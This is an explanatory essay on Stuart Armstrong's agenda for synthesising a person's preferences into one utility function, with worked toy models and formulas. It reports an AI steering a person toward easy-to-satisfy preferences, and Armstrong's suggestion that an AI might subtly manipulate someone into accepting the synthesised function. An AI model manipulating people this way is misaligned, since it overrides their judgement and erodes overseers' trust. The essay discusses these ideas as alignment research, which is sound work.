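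1. Preferences about the world, such as wanting some human being to understand black holes.
2. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself.
3. Meta-preferences about one's other preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.
4. Meta-preferences about the synthesis, the procedure that combines all the others. A philosopher might want it to give simple preferences extra weight.
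5. Meta-preferences that refer to themselves and may contradict themselves. Someone might insist, for example, that her true preferences are never the ones a machine attributes to her.
6. Global meta-preferences about the outcome, such as wanting the finished utility function not to lead to disaster.

Armstrong calls self-contradictory preferences a perennial problem and leaves them out when constructing the utility function. He uses global preferences mainly to check the result, and includes all the others in the function.

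### What would brain data have to provide?

Even if preferences are inside the head, a very good brain scan isn't enough to find them. Armstrong explains why in *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, which is the position the impossibility theorem describes. White-box access also reveals the algorithm that produces the behaviour. With structured white-box access, a term Armstrong coined, the observer also knows what the parts of the algorithm are for, as if each had a label such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector". People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. For example, they can see a speaker freeze on stage and know that she is probably afraid.

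Even a perfect scan gives only white-box access. Suppose it reveals three modules, two of which take in observations and pass signals to the third, which chooses actions. Natural labels would be "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", but swapping the first two would not change the diagram. Armstrong points out that if nothing constrains the labels, one of the modules could just as well be "tuna".

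Choosing the simplest algorithm is a very effective way to decide among the many that produce the same behaviour, but choosing the simplest labels for its parts favours bad answers. An analyst can avoid specifying where the boundaries lie by reducing "beliefs" and "preferences" to mere conduits and calling everything else the action selector. The result is almost identical to the indifferent planner.

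Armstrong proposes making the concept of a preference so rich that only clear preferences fit it. He calls the necessary additions structural assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes in them tend to accompany personal crises, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. People have to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can reveal at most the unlabelled algorithm. In his optimistic scenario, a few of them are enough for a machine to learn how humans understand each other and to divide a brain into plausible parts. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples can't separate them.

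Armstrong acknowledges that it is an empirical question which scenario is closer to the truth. One commenter argued for optimism, using a hockey match as an example. When the teams change ends, anyone who knows what each side is trying to do can easily predict how play will change, so an AI should also find the idea of a preference useful. Armstrong answered that humans have a built-in understanding of other minds, and a division that is simple for them may not be simple for a machine without it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the agenda, but compares its own view to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods backed by large amounts of computation tend to beat knowledge built in by hand, which would include a list of structural assumptions.

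Another commenter doubted that preferences are part of the algorithm. Onlookers might instead calculate them from many parts at once, using a formula that exists only in their own heads. Armstrong agreed that "preference" is a way of interpreting a robot or another person, and suggested that it might become a natural category once someone had defined it carefully enough. If preferences are partly a matter of interpretation, the AI has no independent fact against which to check its answer. One reader of the agenda drew this conclusion, and Armstrong replied that it was one of his reasons for talking about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

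Philosophers of mind have raised a related difficulty about certain neural networks. Because the same connections store every item, nobody can say which belief or desire took part in which inference. If brains work this way, an analyst may never find a component that is the dieter's wish to lose weight. One response is to credit creatures with beliefs and desires whenever they behave appropriately, whatever the mechanism. Armstrong can hardly adopt this response, since he had proved that behaviour does not determine desires.

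An AI scanning the dieter's brain would also have to distinguish her own preferences from those she attributes to other people. When she imagines what her sister would like for her birthday, her brain contains a small model of her sister, including her sister's likes and dislikes. The critic who put this point to Armstrong also predicted that most neuroscientists would doubt that their methods could do the job within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had perhaps been glib about neuroscience, and that this part of the plan was closer to science fiction for the moment. The critic still considered it the most promising approach to learning values.

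In the interview, Armstrong suggested starting modestly, by having people write down what they are thinking while researchers look for corresponding changes in the brain. He also hoped the definition would be useful without any scans. A designer who relies on what people say they want can work out when to expect lies if the designer knows that the real target is what those people model in their minds.

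### How can anyone tell what a mental symbol means?

To interpret "I wish I was rich", an AI has to find whatever in the woman's brain stands for "I", for "rich" and for wishing. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a symbol in a mind gets its meaning without a theorist to interpret it. Armstrong treats an internal variable as meaning "rich" to the extent that knowing its value helps an observer predict wealth in the world.

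Armstrong gives the example of a pattern of neural firing that supposedly refers to rabbits. An observer can check whether the pattern predicts that a rabbit is nearby, or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If someone proposes that another pattern stands for hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the proposal is terrible, and linking the pattern to sex is much better. These tests suit perception better than wishes. A woman who wishes she were rich may have no wealth near her, so the observer would have to identify the pattern when she does see wealth, and then assume that it means the same when she daydreams.

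An analyst who is free to choose any internal variable, however complicated, can also find one that matches by accident. Armstrong calls this symbol grounding overfitting. Suppose the woman meets twenty people, some rich and some poor, and the analyst looks for a combination of neurons that is active for exactly the rich ones. A combination that fires at random, with even odds, matches all twenty with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. If the analyst tries ten million combinations like this, about ten will match perfectly and have nothing to do with wealth. Meeting more people would rule out those ten, but an analyst who can keep making the combinations more complicated can fit the new people too. The analyst therefore needs to limit the candidate variables before starting the search.

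Even a genuine match can leave a symbol's meaning open. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong considers a neural network trained in an environment where every cat is black and every black object is a cat. Its output works equally well as a symbol for "cat" and for "black". He argues that the question of which it means has no answer within that environment. Answering it would require showing the network a white cat or a black dog.

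Human concepts also have what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, the other concepts and features that normally vary together with them. Wealth usually comes with security, a comfortable home and other people's respect. When the woman wishes she were rich, she may be thinking of any or all of these, and in ordinary life it makes little difference which. Since partial preferences mostly concern ordinary life, Armstrong thinks an approximate grounding is good enough for them, even if the philosophical problem remains unsolved.

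Armstrong uses the same idea to answer a different worry, that an AI that borrowed a person's mental models might also inherit their narrowness and so be no better at helping than she is. His example is the rule that one should help someone who is drowning if it is easy to do so. "Drowning" and "help" are labels for categories with clear central cases and vague edges. Once an AI has worked out what the labels refer to, it can see that her preference is strong in the central cases and weaker towards the edges. It can then rescue someone using methods she has never heard of.

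### Preferences that nobody has formed yet

A person uses very few of her preferences at any given moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about her taste in music or her political beliefs, though she could if asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong calls such preferences accessible but not accessed. He gets at them by imagining short interventions, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on a television in the background. Any of these may lead her to form a mental model and make a judgement within it, which she needn't say aloud because only the thought matters.

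Armstrong takes a short period, such as a week, and considers every brief intervention that might come first in that period. Each would lead the person to some model and judgement, and together these make up her basic preferences at that time. Because he considers only the first intervention, he rules out sequences of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. Questions that set off a long chain of reasoning produce what *Simple and composite partial preferences* calls composite preferences, which combine many separate judgements. Armstrong wants to distinguish these from single reactions.

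Some of the questions are about things she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls these questions one-step hypotheticals. He compares them to the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong wants only the woman's first reaction, as she is now, to a new problem.

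A commenter, Avturchin, asked whether such a question reveals a hidden preference or forces a choice that the person might have made differently on another day. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expected answers to new questions to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar ones, but he also expected the contradictions to follow an informative pattern.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong imagines someone putting a price on a small violin. Her average answer across many hypothetical questions is about 5.5, but the price varies with the time of day and with whether the description includes the accurate word "handmade". Her evening valuations are higher but fewer, so giving them more weight raises the average. With invented numbers, suppose four morning questions yield a price of 4, three at midday yield 6, and one in the evening yields 10. The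 plain average is 5.5, but counting each time of day equally gives about 6.7. The right figure depends on whether her morning or evening self represents her better, and on whether her liking for handmade things is genuine or a passing reaction to a pleasant word. Armstrong would consult her meta-preferences on both questions.

In practice an AI could ask only one or perhaps two questions before her attitude to the violin changed, and it would have to estimate the rest. From watching her value other things, the AI might already know that she offers more in the evening and responds to certain words, and it could correct a single answer accordingly. Armstrong assumes here that early answers are reliable and later ones are distorted. The commenter tailcalled questioned this, since opinions usually become more valid when people think for longer. Reflection does correct mistakes, but a questioner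 with an interest in the result can also steer it. An AI that acts on the same utility function it is still learning has such an interest, because it would benefit from teaching her preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believed there were ways to remove that incentive.

First reactions can also be wrong about the future. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and believes she will want them tomorrow, when she will actually want oranges. The post treats this as a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time.

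### When a concept breaks down

Some of the questions will be about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong gives the answers less weight, partly because the situations are unfamiliar and partly because the web of connotations may have broken. A conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense. Sometimes the preference rests on a factual error, as when someone wrongly imagines that a success will bring lasting satisfaction. Armstrong also suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations, so that an AI avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. A future can differ from the present without being extreme in this sense. In the interview he counts the world of *Star Trek* as perfectly ordinary, because its characters face their decisions with concepts that we already have.

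Less exotic concepts can break down as well. Many shoppers prefer "natural" food, but the word gives little guidance once people can make food in enough new ways. Armstrong suggests going back to the web of connotations. Here, "natural" suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which are each easier to apply to new foods. A shopper who objects to artificial genetic modification might accept the same crop if it were produced by selective breeding, but not if she objects to optimising plants so aggressively by any method. The AI has to find out the reason for her preference, and her meta-preferences may be the best evidence.

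This works for "natural" because the connotations are clearer than the word itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, raised a case where they aren't. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences into full ones that compare all possible universes. Dai replied that he valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this preference, because he couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. He thought this looked like a very hard philosophical problem. He added that humans seem to tackle such problems by doing philosophy, and that if we understood what that involves, we might be able to teach it to an AI.

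Armstrong answered that the difficulty belonged to the symbol grounding part of the agenda, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet handle it at all. That classification is sensible, but it doesn't make the problem easier. Grounding a symbol by prediction requires evidence to test the prediction. There is plenty of evidence about wealth or rabbits, and for human happiness there are at least faces, words and the observer's own experience. But nobody has an independent way to check a guess about the experiences of an unfamiliar physical system.

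In the same exchange Armstrong said he was unsure whether partial preferences need to cover every possible world before they are combined. If they don't, an AI could leave many strange systems undecided and deal only with those its actions would affect. But in the interview he also discusses an AI powerful enough to create vast numbers of intelligent entities, which would need to determine whether those entities would have experiences before creating them.

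## How were conflicting preferences to become one utility function?

Suppose an AI has found the dieter's partial preferences and given each a weight. She prefers fruit to cake when she pictures the bathroom scales, and cake to fruit when she can smell it. She also doesn't want to offend her host, and she would like to be someone who keeps her resolutions. Armstrong's 2019 agenda sets out a procedure for turning preferences like these into a single function $U_H$, where $H$ is the person at one moment or over a short period. The function scores states of the world together with states of $H$. These states include the past, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead.

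Armstrong wanted the procedure to be adequate rather than elegant, because he feared that pursuing elegance would mean sacrificing genuine preferences. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he applies a simplified version to population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. He is very reluctant to discard any preference and would rather give it a very low weight, because a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions and he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple.

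Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people tend to have strong opinions about this half of the plan because they can see how the building blocks might fit together. He thought the other half, finding the building blocks, was more important.

### Grouping, generalising and adding

The AI first groups similar partial preferences, using the webs of connotations around the concepts in them, and then extends each group to cover every possible situation. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence, violation and theft, though it would still cover only that one aspect of what the person wants. Without this step, the AI could produce a function that agreed with every comparison the person had made but was useless in other situations.

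The person's own concepts can help the AI group her preferences. If she wants to be free of bias, she has some idea of what bias is, and the AI can use that idea to separate her biased preferences from the rest. The AI also has to find the preferences underneath those that rest on mistakes. For example, she may want to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI would then record her wishes for happiness and respect, and would steer her away from him if she were deluded about what dating him would bring.

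Once every group covers every situation, the groups will conflict. Armstrong thinks this is less of a problem than it looks, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. Suppose charity work alone scores 10 for altruism and 0 for aggression, murder scores −50 and 10, and charity work with gaming in the evenings scores 9 and 8. The compromise has the highest total, 17, so adding the scores selects it without anyone having to program it in.

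Adding scores requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. *Toy model piece 2* has 101 possible worlds, numbered from 0 to 100. One preference favours higher numbers throughout. Another is indifferent up to 94 and favours lower numbers after that. In Armstrong's raw scores, each step above 94 adds 2 points on the first preference and subtracts 2 on the second, so with equal weights the worlds from 94 to 100 tie. He then rescales each preference by the gap between its best world and its average world. That gap is 100 for the first preference but only about 0.42 for the second, because most worlds tie for best on it. After rescaling, each step above 94 adds 0.02 on the first preference and subtracts about 4.8 on the second, so world 94 is clearly the best. Armstrong calls his choice of rescaling method "somewhat arbitrary".

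The alternative is to derive the scale from the person. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong writes that the ideal is to copy how people trade off their preferences. To do that, an AI would have to imagine the dieter in situations where she has much more of some things she wants and much less of others. These situations are far from her present one, and her preferences are least reliable there.

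### Replacing the sum

Armstrong soon found that adding rescaled preferences fails even in small cases. *Toy model piece 5* gives an example with letters, replaced here with desserts. A woman prefers fruit to yoghurt, fruit to cake, yoghurt to cake, yoghurt to crisps and yoghurt to biscuits, all with weight 1. Each comparison adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. Fruit wins twice and scores 1. Yoghurt wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1, even though she prefers fruit to yoghurt. If she is then asked about yoghurt and ice cream and chooses yoghurt, yoghurt overtakes fruit because it came up in more questions.

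His replacement treats each preference as a spring that tries to hold two outcomes a certain distance apart. If she prefers $x_i$ to $y_i$ with weight $w_i$, the spring pulls the gap between their utilities towards $w_i$. The AI chooses the utility function $U$ that strains the springs least, which means minimising an "energy". When each preference compares a single pair, this is

$$E(U) = \sum_i w_i \bigl(w_i - (U(x_i) - U(y_i))\bigr)^2.$$

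For the desserts, this puts yoghurt at 0, fruit at 2/3, cake at −2/3, and crisps and biscuits at −1. Fruit now ranks above yoghurt, and further questions about yoghurt and some new dessert would not change that.

The weight appears twice in the formula because Armstrong uses it to measure both how much better one outcome is than another and how much it matters to get their order right. He concedes that these could differ in other agents, but says that in humans they generally seem to be the same thing. That is doubtful, because someone can be quite certain that she slightly prefers one brand of tea, yet the formula would let almost any stronger preference override that order.

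### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

The fullest worked example of the procedure is *Full toy model for preference learning*, in which Armstrong applies it to an imaginary robot. Red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot can pick them up and drop them on the floor or into bins. Armstrong imagines that it was sloppily trained, so its preferences are a jumble. They have these average weights:

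| Comparison | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin is better than wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin is better than floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor is better than wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor is better than belt | 2 | 0 |

The robot cares less about bleggs, so each of their weights is 3 lower, except the last, which is 0 because weights can't be negative. The robot also dislikes any object moving one step to the right on the belt, with weight 1.

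These preferences conflict slightly. The first row asks for a gap of 20 between a rube in the right bin and one in the wrong bin, while the next two rows together ask for 24. Set the floor at 0, the right bin at $v$ and the wrong bin at $-v$. The energy is then

$$20(20 - 2v)^2 + 2 \times 12(12 - v)^2,$$

which is smallest when $v = 1088/104$, or about 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. Leaving the belt aside, the robot's first utility function is therefore $10.46V_r + 8.60V_b$, where $V_r$ is 1 for a rube in the right bin and −1 for a rube in the wrong one, and $V_b$ does the same for bleggs.

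Each step to the right is worse than the last, so Armstrong expected a blegg on the belt to score 0, −1, −2 and −3 from left to right, and −4 once it left the room. The procedure instead gave scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which ranked a blegg at the start of the belt above one on the floor. The robot's preferences don't compare bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, even indirectly. The procedure still has to put both groups on one scale, and by default it gives them the same average.

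### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about which of their preferences ought to count. Many give priority to those they think of as moral, and *Moral as a preference label* treats this as a meta-preference for giving extra weight to a class of preferences, "whatever that turns out to mean". What belongs in the class is often unclear. For example, many people have strong and rather moral feelings about popular entertainment.

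In Armstrong's procedure, meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. The robot has a meta-preference, with weight 1, that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This moves each weight by 1 towards the symmetrical value, so the rube weights in the first three rows fall to 19, 11 and 11 and the blegg weights rise to 18, 10 and 10. Minimising the energy again gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs, which reduces the difference from 1.86 to 0.62. A meta-preference with weight 1.5 would have removed the difference.

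Another meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the weights of both belt preferences to zero, which removes the odd belt scores. Armstrong admits that this may seem surprising, because those scores ran from 2 down to −4.44 (for a rube that leaves the room). But the meta-preference acts on the weights of 2 and 1 that produced the scores, so the size of the scores makes no difference. A mild meta-preference can therefore remove a consideration that looked important in the utility function.

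The procedure needs the preferences ordered so that each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the method as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level. The direction can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dieter wants cake with weight 6 and fruit with weight 4.5. She also wants to be less ruled by appetite, with weight 2, and at the level above she wants to stop being so hard on herself, with weight 1. Working down, the top preference reduces the one about appetite from 2 to 1, which then reduces cake from 6 to 5, so cake still outweighs fruit. If the AI started at the bottom, cake would fall to 4 and fruit would outweigh it before the AI had considered her wish to be easier on herself.

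A preference doesn't gain force by being higher in the order. Armstrong's example is a vague desire to comply with some formal standard of behaviour, which need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. A reader who cared a great deal about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, asked whether the synthesis would let those facts dominate if they existed. Armstrong applied the same rule and said it would not. He accepted that the feeling was strong, but he was certain it was not absurdly strong compared with what the reader felt at other moments, so it would get a large share of the reader's moral preferences and no more. The moral facts would be guaranteed to dominate only if someone wrote that into the synthesis process from outside.

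Armstrong was more willing to concede on the method as a whole. When a commenter on *A theory of human values* warned that uncertainty about the nature of ethics was a source of risk, he replied that he would defer to anyone with a specific theory and compelling reasons to follow it.

### Letting people change the method

Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. Armstrong allows these if they concern how the AI combines a person's preferences, but not if they set a condition on the finished utility function, $U_H$. For example, he allows "Simple preferences should be given extra weight in $U_H$" but not "$U_H$ should be simple".

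The AI combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to adjust that method for lower-level preferences. It does so even for a philosopher who rejects the standard method, because letting each preference determine how it is counted could leave the AI with no answer. For example, a person might have equally strong preferences for a simple moral system and for preserving the complexity of human values, and each would favour a different method. Preferences could also affect their own weight through feedback. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could raise its own weight, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and could undermine itself. Armstrong would let people decide more of this if someone found a method that always reached an answer and never boosted a preference through feedback.

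The robot has a meta-preference of this kind. It gave slightly different answers when Armstrong's imagined questioner changed the wording, so each weight has a standard deviation, and the robot would like to subtract this from the weight as a penalty for uncertainty. With standard deviations of 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for the comparisons with the floor, the weights fall to 18, 9 and 9 for rubes and 17, 8 and 8 for bleggs. The scores become 9.00 and 8.40. How far this result should replace the earlier one depends on the weight $w$ of the robot's wish and on a weight $d$ for the standard method. If the two are equal and the AI takes the average, the final ranking is:

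1. a rube in the right bin (9.42)
2. a blegg in the right bin (8.81)
3. anything on the floor or the belt (0)
4. a blegg in the wrong bin (−8.81)
5. a rube in the wrong bin (−9.42)

Armstrong points out that $d$ is critical. Ordinary meta-preferences need weights only relative to each other, which the person can in principle supply. But nothing in the robot's mind corresponds to the weight of a method it has never heard of, so the designer has to choose one.

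*Toy model 6* considers having the AI explain to the person that two of her preferences contradict each other, then ask for her verdict. This is one way of bringing rationality into the process. Armstrong notes that the verdict could depend on how the AI phrased the explanation.

After the exercise, he thought there might be a cleaner way of combining partial preferences. He also admitted that he had assumed away the part most in need of a real machine-learning system. He had put noise and trivial differences into the robot's answers himself, then declared that an algorithm would recognise them as noise. With people, the weights would be much harder to obtain. A reader of the toy model observed that people answering surveys struggle to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, often without realising it. In a discussion of *Inferring utility functions*, about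 fitting such functions to comparisons, a commenter judged that collecting the preferences is the expensive part in practice. $U_H$ would draw on millions of preferences, most of them answers to hypothetical questions that nobody will ever ask.

### What the robot makes of purple objects

The toy model also tests the step that extends preferences to new situations. Purple cubes and purple eggs begin to appear, and Armstrong offers three ways to extend the robot's utility function to them. The robot can ignore them, which requires a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube. It can treat them as partial rubes and bleggs, so that an object that is half rube earns half the reward. Or it can use two spare bins in the middle, one for purple cubes and one for purple eggs. All three give the same result for every object the robot has already sorted. The choice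 among them depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extend concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences if it has any that apply.

Then much stranger objects arrive. Some are alive, some float, and some radiate glorious light. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about putting rubes and bleggs in the right bins, it has no reason to press the button, because it loses nothing by ignoring the strange objects. If it also has its old preferences about the belt, every unsorted object might be a rube or a blegg that it is letting out of the room. Letting out an object that counts as half of each could lose the robot up to $0.5 \times 4.44 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.22$ in utility, so a cautious robot might value the button at up to that amount. Armstrong had earlier let the robot's wish for tidiness delete the belt preferences as ugly and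 unjustified, which removed the only part of the utility function that gave the robot any reason for caution.

### Preferences about who one is

Armstrong's default is to add preferences about the world but combine preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, more gently. He told the Future of Life Institute that identity preferences tend to be more fragile, and that he didn't want to lose too much on any of them. He therefore suggested a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest of several scores:

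$$\mathrm{smin}(a, b) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\bigl(e^{-\lambda a} + e^{-\lambda b}\bigr).$$

A larger $\lambda$ brings it closer to the strict minimum. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and to be kind. One way of life would score 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another would score 5 and 4. With $\lambda = 1$:

- The sums are 10 and 9, so the first life wins.
- The smooth minimums are about 0 and 3.69, so the second life wins.

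Armstrong also describes the smooth minimum as having strongly diminishing returns to any one preference. Once someone is very honest, more honesty can't make up for unkindness.

Armstrong also illustrates this with the toy model, by adding a second robot to the room. When asked beforehand, the original robot says it doesn't mind which of them sorts the objects, so its utility would be $U + U'$, where $U$ is its own sorting score and $U'$ is the other robot's. In the middle of the job, it turns out to mind being behind, and its answers now fit the minimum of $2U$ and $U + U'$. If it has 10 points and the other robot has 30, $2U$ is 20 and $U + U'$ is 40, so only its own work can raise the minimum. If the scores are reversed, the values are 60 and 40, and both robots' work counts equally. Armstrong smooths this minimum as well. If the robot has a meta-preference for relying on what its preferences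 will turn out to be, the synthesis uses the second formula, even though the robot sincerely predicts the first.

To use a minimum, the AI has to know what counts as zero kindness, which it doesn't need to know to use a sum. If we add 6 to the kindness score of both lives in the earlier example, the sums become 16 and 15, and the first life still scores higher. But the smooth minimums become about 5.98 and 4.99, so the first life now scores higher on that measure too. Comparisons between pairs of outcomes can't reveal the zero point, because the energy formula fixes utilities only up to an added constant. Armstrong's ultimate answer is that the person's own way of trading things off should decide how the AI combines them, which would make the smooth minimum a fallback guess.

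### Does the result have to be a utility function?

A utility function is one of several possible end products. Armstrong chose it mainly for its stability, and he expected people to push their own preferences towards that form as they gained more control over their minds. Utility functions are also easier to move between agents or situations than other ways of representing a goal.

Armstrong rejected another kind of stability that many philosophers find attractive. In reflective equilibrium, a person revises her preferences and her views about them until they all agree. He objected that this is easiest to reach with very simple preferences, or almost none. People who start with very different values might also reach the same equilibrium, which to him would mean that the process had discarded most of their original values.

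One commenter on the agenda agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that it should produce a utility function. His example was a robot that lets people correct it, a property called corrigibility. A reliable test for corrigibility would examine how the robot makes decisions and score that decision process. But a utility function scores states of the world, so the designer would also have to convert world states to decision processes and the test's scores to utilities. The robot would then have to predict which world states each decision process would lead to. Each conversion could introduce errors, and a robot much better at prediction than its designer could exploit connections that the designer never saw. The commenter accepted that scoring world states might still be unavoidable, since tying goals to the history of the real world could be what keeps them stable as the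 robot becomes more intelligent.

Despite this objection, a utility function may still be able to express corrigibility. A robot's decision process is part of the world, so a function over world-histories can in principle score it. Whether that works depends on what the function takes as input, which Armstrong had left vague. Another reader asked him what the states were and whether they included the AI's own internal state. The reader argued that other designs might let the AI learn a suitable description of the world over time, but a utility function fixed at the start would need one from the outset.

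*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the different problem that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career abroad and staying near her parents. If the two were exactly equal, an extra ten pounds a year would settle the matter in favour of the career, but it usually doesn't. A utility function can only rank one option above the other or make them equal, so it can't represent her state of mind. The paper also disputes that people or AI systems ought to follow expected utility theory, which tells an agent to choose the option with the highest average utility over the possible outcomes.

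The robot's odd belt scores are a small example of the same problem. Its preferences didn't compare bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, so the procedure supplied a comparison. Armstrong could reply that an AI that has to act can't leave every such question open, and that he never claimed to be discovering an existing ranking. When he ranked the *Star Wars* films, he thought *Revenge of the Sith* was decent and wanted to place it higher, but it lost to every film outside the prequel trilogy when he compared them one at a time. He concluded that his ranking had not existed until he made it, and that he could have arrived at a different one. This matters more for the woman deciding about her career, because some of the ranking an AI acts on would come from its designers' defaults.

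### Preferences that refer to themselves

The procedure works down an ordered list, so it cannot handle a preference that refers to itself. Armstrong's example is "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference. Suppose it has weight 3 and, as in the toy model, a meta-preference subtracts its weight from whatever it opposes. It then penalises itself down to 0. A preference with weight 0 penalises nothing, so its weight returns to 3 and the cycle repeats. One could stop at 1.5, where the remaining weight equals the penalty, but the designer would have to supply that rule. The opposite preference, that simple meta-preferences should have extra weight, would rise from 3 to 6 to 9 and keep growing without limit.

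Placing the preference above all the others and applying it only to those below would prevent both loops. But the person said "all", so an AI that exempted her statement from the rule she gave would be following a different preference. Armstrong leaves such preferences out of the synthesis. He thought outright logical contradictions looked solvable with methods for handling uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

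Armstrong worried more that people tend to reject values simply because someone has imposed them. If an AI told the dieter that it had worked out what she really wanted, she might well answer "no!", whatever it had worked out. In effect she would hold the preference "reject any $U_H$ that any synthesis process computes", which no choice of $U_H$ can satisfy. He considered this preference weak but present in almost everyone.

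Tim Genewein suggested involving people in constructing $U_H$ to make them more willing to accept it. The AI could draft a first version and refine it with the person. Armstrong added that if the designers were confident that $U_H$ was fairly safe, they might want the AI to manipulate the person subtly towards accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change $U_H$ when she objected. The commenter argued that she might eventually learn that being capricious with her AI did her no good, but if she discovered the manipulation, she would trust the AI less and have a better reason to rebel.

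## Would the synthesised utility function be safe to act on?

In 2019 Armstrong estimated a more than 10% chance that his agenda could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. The first figure is much lower because a safe AI would require a powerful machine to act on $U_H$, or on whatever version of it can be computed, without causing a disaster. Other methods might need only a clear definition of what they are meant to approximate.

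For example, an assistant might go by what the dieter says she wants. When its designers noticed that she lies to her hosts about their cake, they would add an exception, then another for the next problem. Armstrong warned that when designers can think of no more exceptions, the remaining failures are probably the ones they can't predict. An AI that knew the exceptions were needed because her words didn't match her mental model could add new ones itself.

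Armstrong said he saw many gaps in how to implement the agenda but no large conceptual holes. He added that the organisers of the original Dartmouth conference, who hoped to develop AI over a summer, could have said the same.

### Would a poor copy be good enough?

$U_H$ depends on millions of hypothetical judgements, so no real AI could compute it exactly. Call the version it can compute $V_H$. Armstrong expected the two to differ considerably by most formal measures, but argued that a world run according to $V_H$ would still score highly on $U_H$. He imagined an AI that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. His argument that a capable AI would not do this runs roughly as follows:

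1. People can see that most people's preferences, taken together, do not favour total loneliness.
2. A very intelligent AI can see this too.
3. It will therefore know that a proper synthesis would not recommend ending human contact, and will avoid doing so.
4. People should be able to recognise any other disaster as a disaster, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

A commenter questioned the step from 2 to 3. As the commenter understood the agenda, a separate algorithm would infer and combine the preferences, then give the finished function to the AI, so the AI could not use its intelligence to improve the function. For example, a machine whose goal was to minimise pain might isolate people even if it understood that they hate loneliness.

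Armstrong replied that the ideal synthesis was meant to define the AI's goal, and that the AI would use its intelligence to approximate that synthesis. An AI with that goal has a reason to correct $V_H$ whenever it finds a mistake. The commenter asked how to make an AI optimise for the output of an idealised procedure. Armstrong answered that designers would give the AI a way to ground human symbols, a definition of what they wanted and a list of valid approximations. The commenter also asked why anyone should trust the ideal procedure. Armstrong referred to the arguments in the rest of the agenda, and said that both questions needed more research.

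His reply closes the gap, but it makes the plan harder to carry out. The designers have to specify the ideal synthesis precisely enough for a machine to aim at it, including the symbol grounding that Wei Dai thought might depend on unsolved philosophy. Step 4 is also doubtful. Armstrong himself had described "siren worlds", which look wonderful to anyone who inspects them but are terrible.

The agenda has other safeguards. The synthesis uses all of a person's preferences, so her strong preference against killing everyone would count against a bad extrapolation that pointed towards doing so. The designers could test the procedure in toy environments, check the result against a few criteria of their own, and appoint a "Last Judge" to inspect it before anyone acts on it. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he would avoid situations where our moral categories break down, because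 a large loss seemed more likely there than a large gain.

### Can an AI allow for its own errors?

Goodhart's law is the usual reason for thinking a good approximation can still be dangerous. Under this law, a measure that tracks something valuable tends to stop doing so once someone optimises hard for the measure. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gave a numerical example, which we can apply to the dieter. Suppose her week is worth $x + 2y$, where $x$ is hours of exercise and $y$ is hours with friends, and she has at most 20 hours for the two combined. She has always spent 10 hours with friends, so her assistant has seen only exercise vary, and it takes $x$ as its goal.

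| Hours of exercise | Hours with friends | The assistant's score | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The assistant helps her until her free hours run out. After that, every extra hour of exercise replaces an hour with friends, and she ends up worse off than she began.

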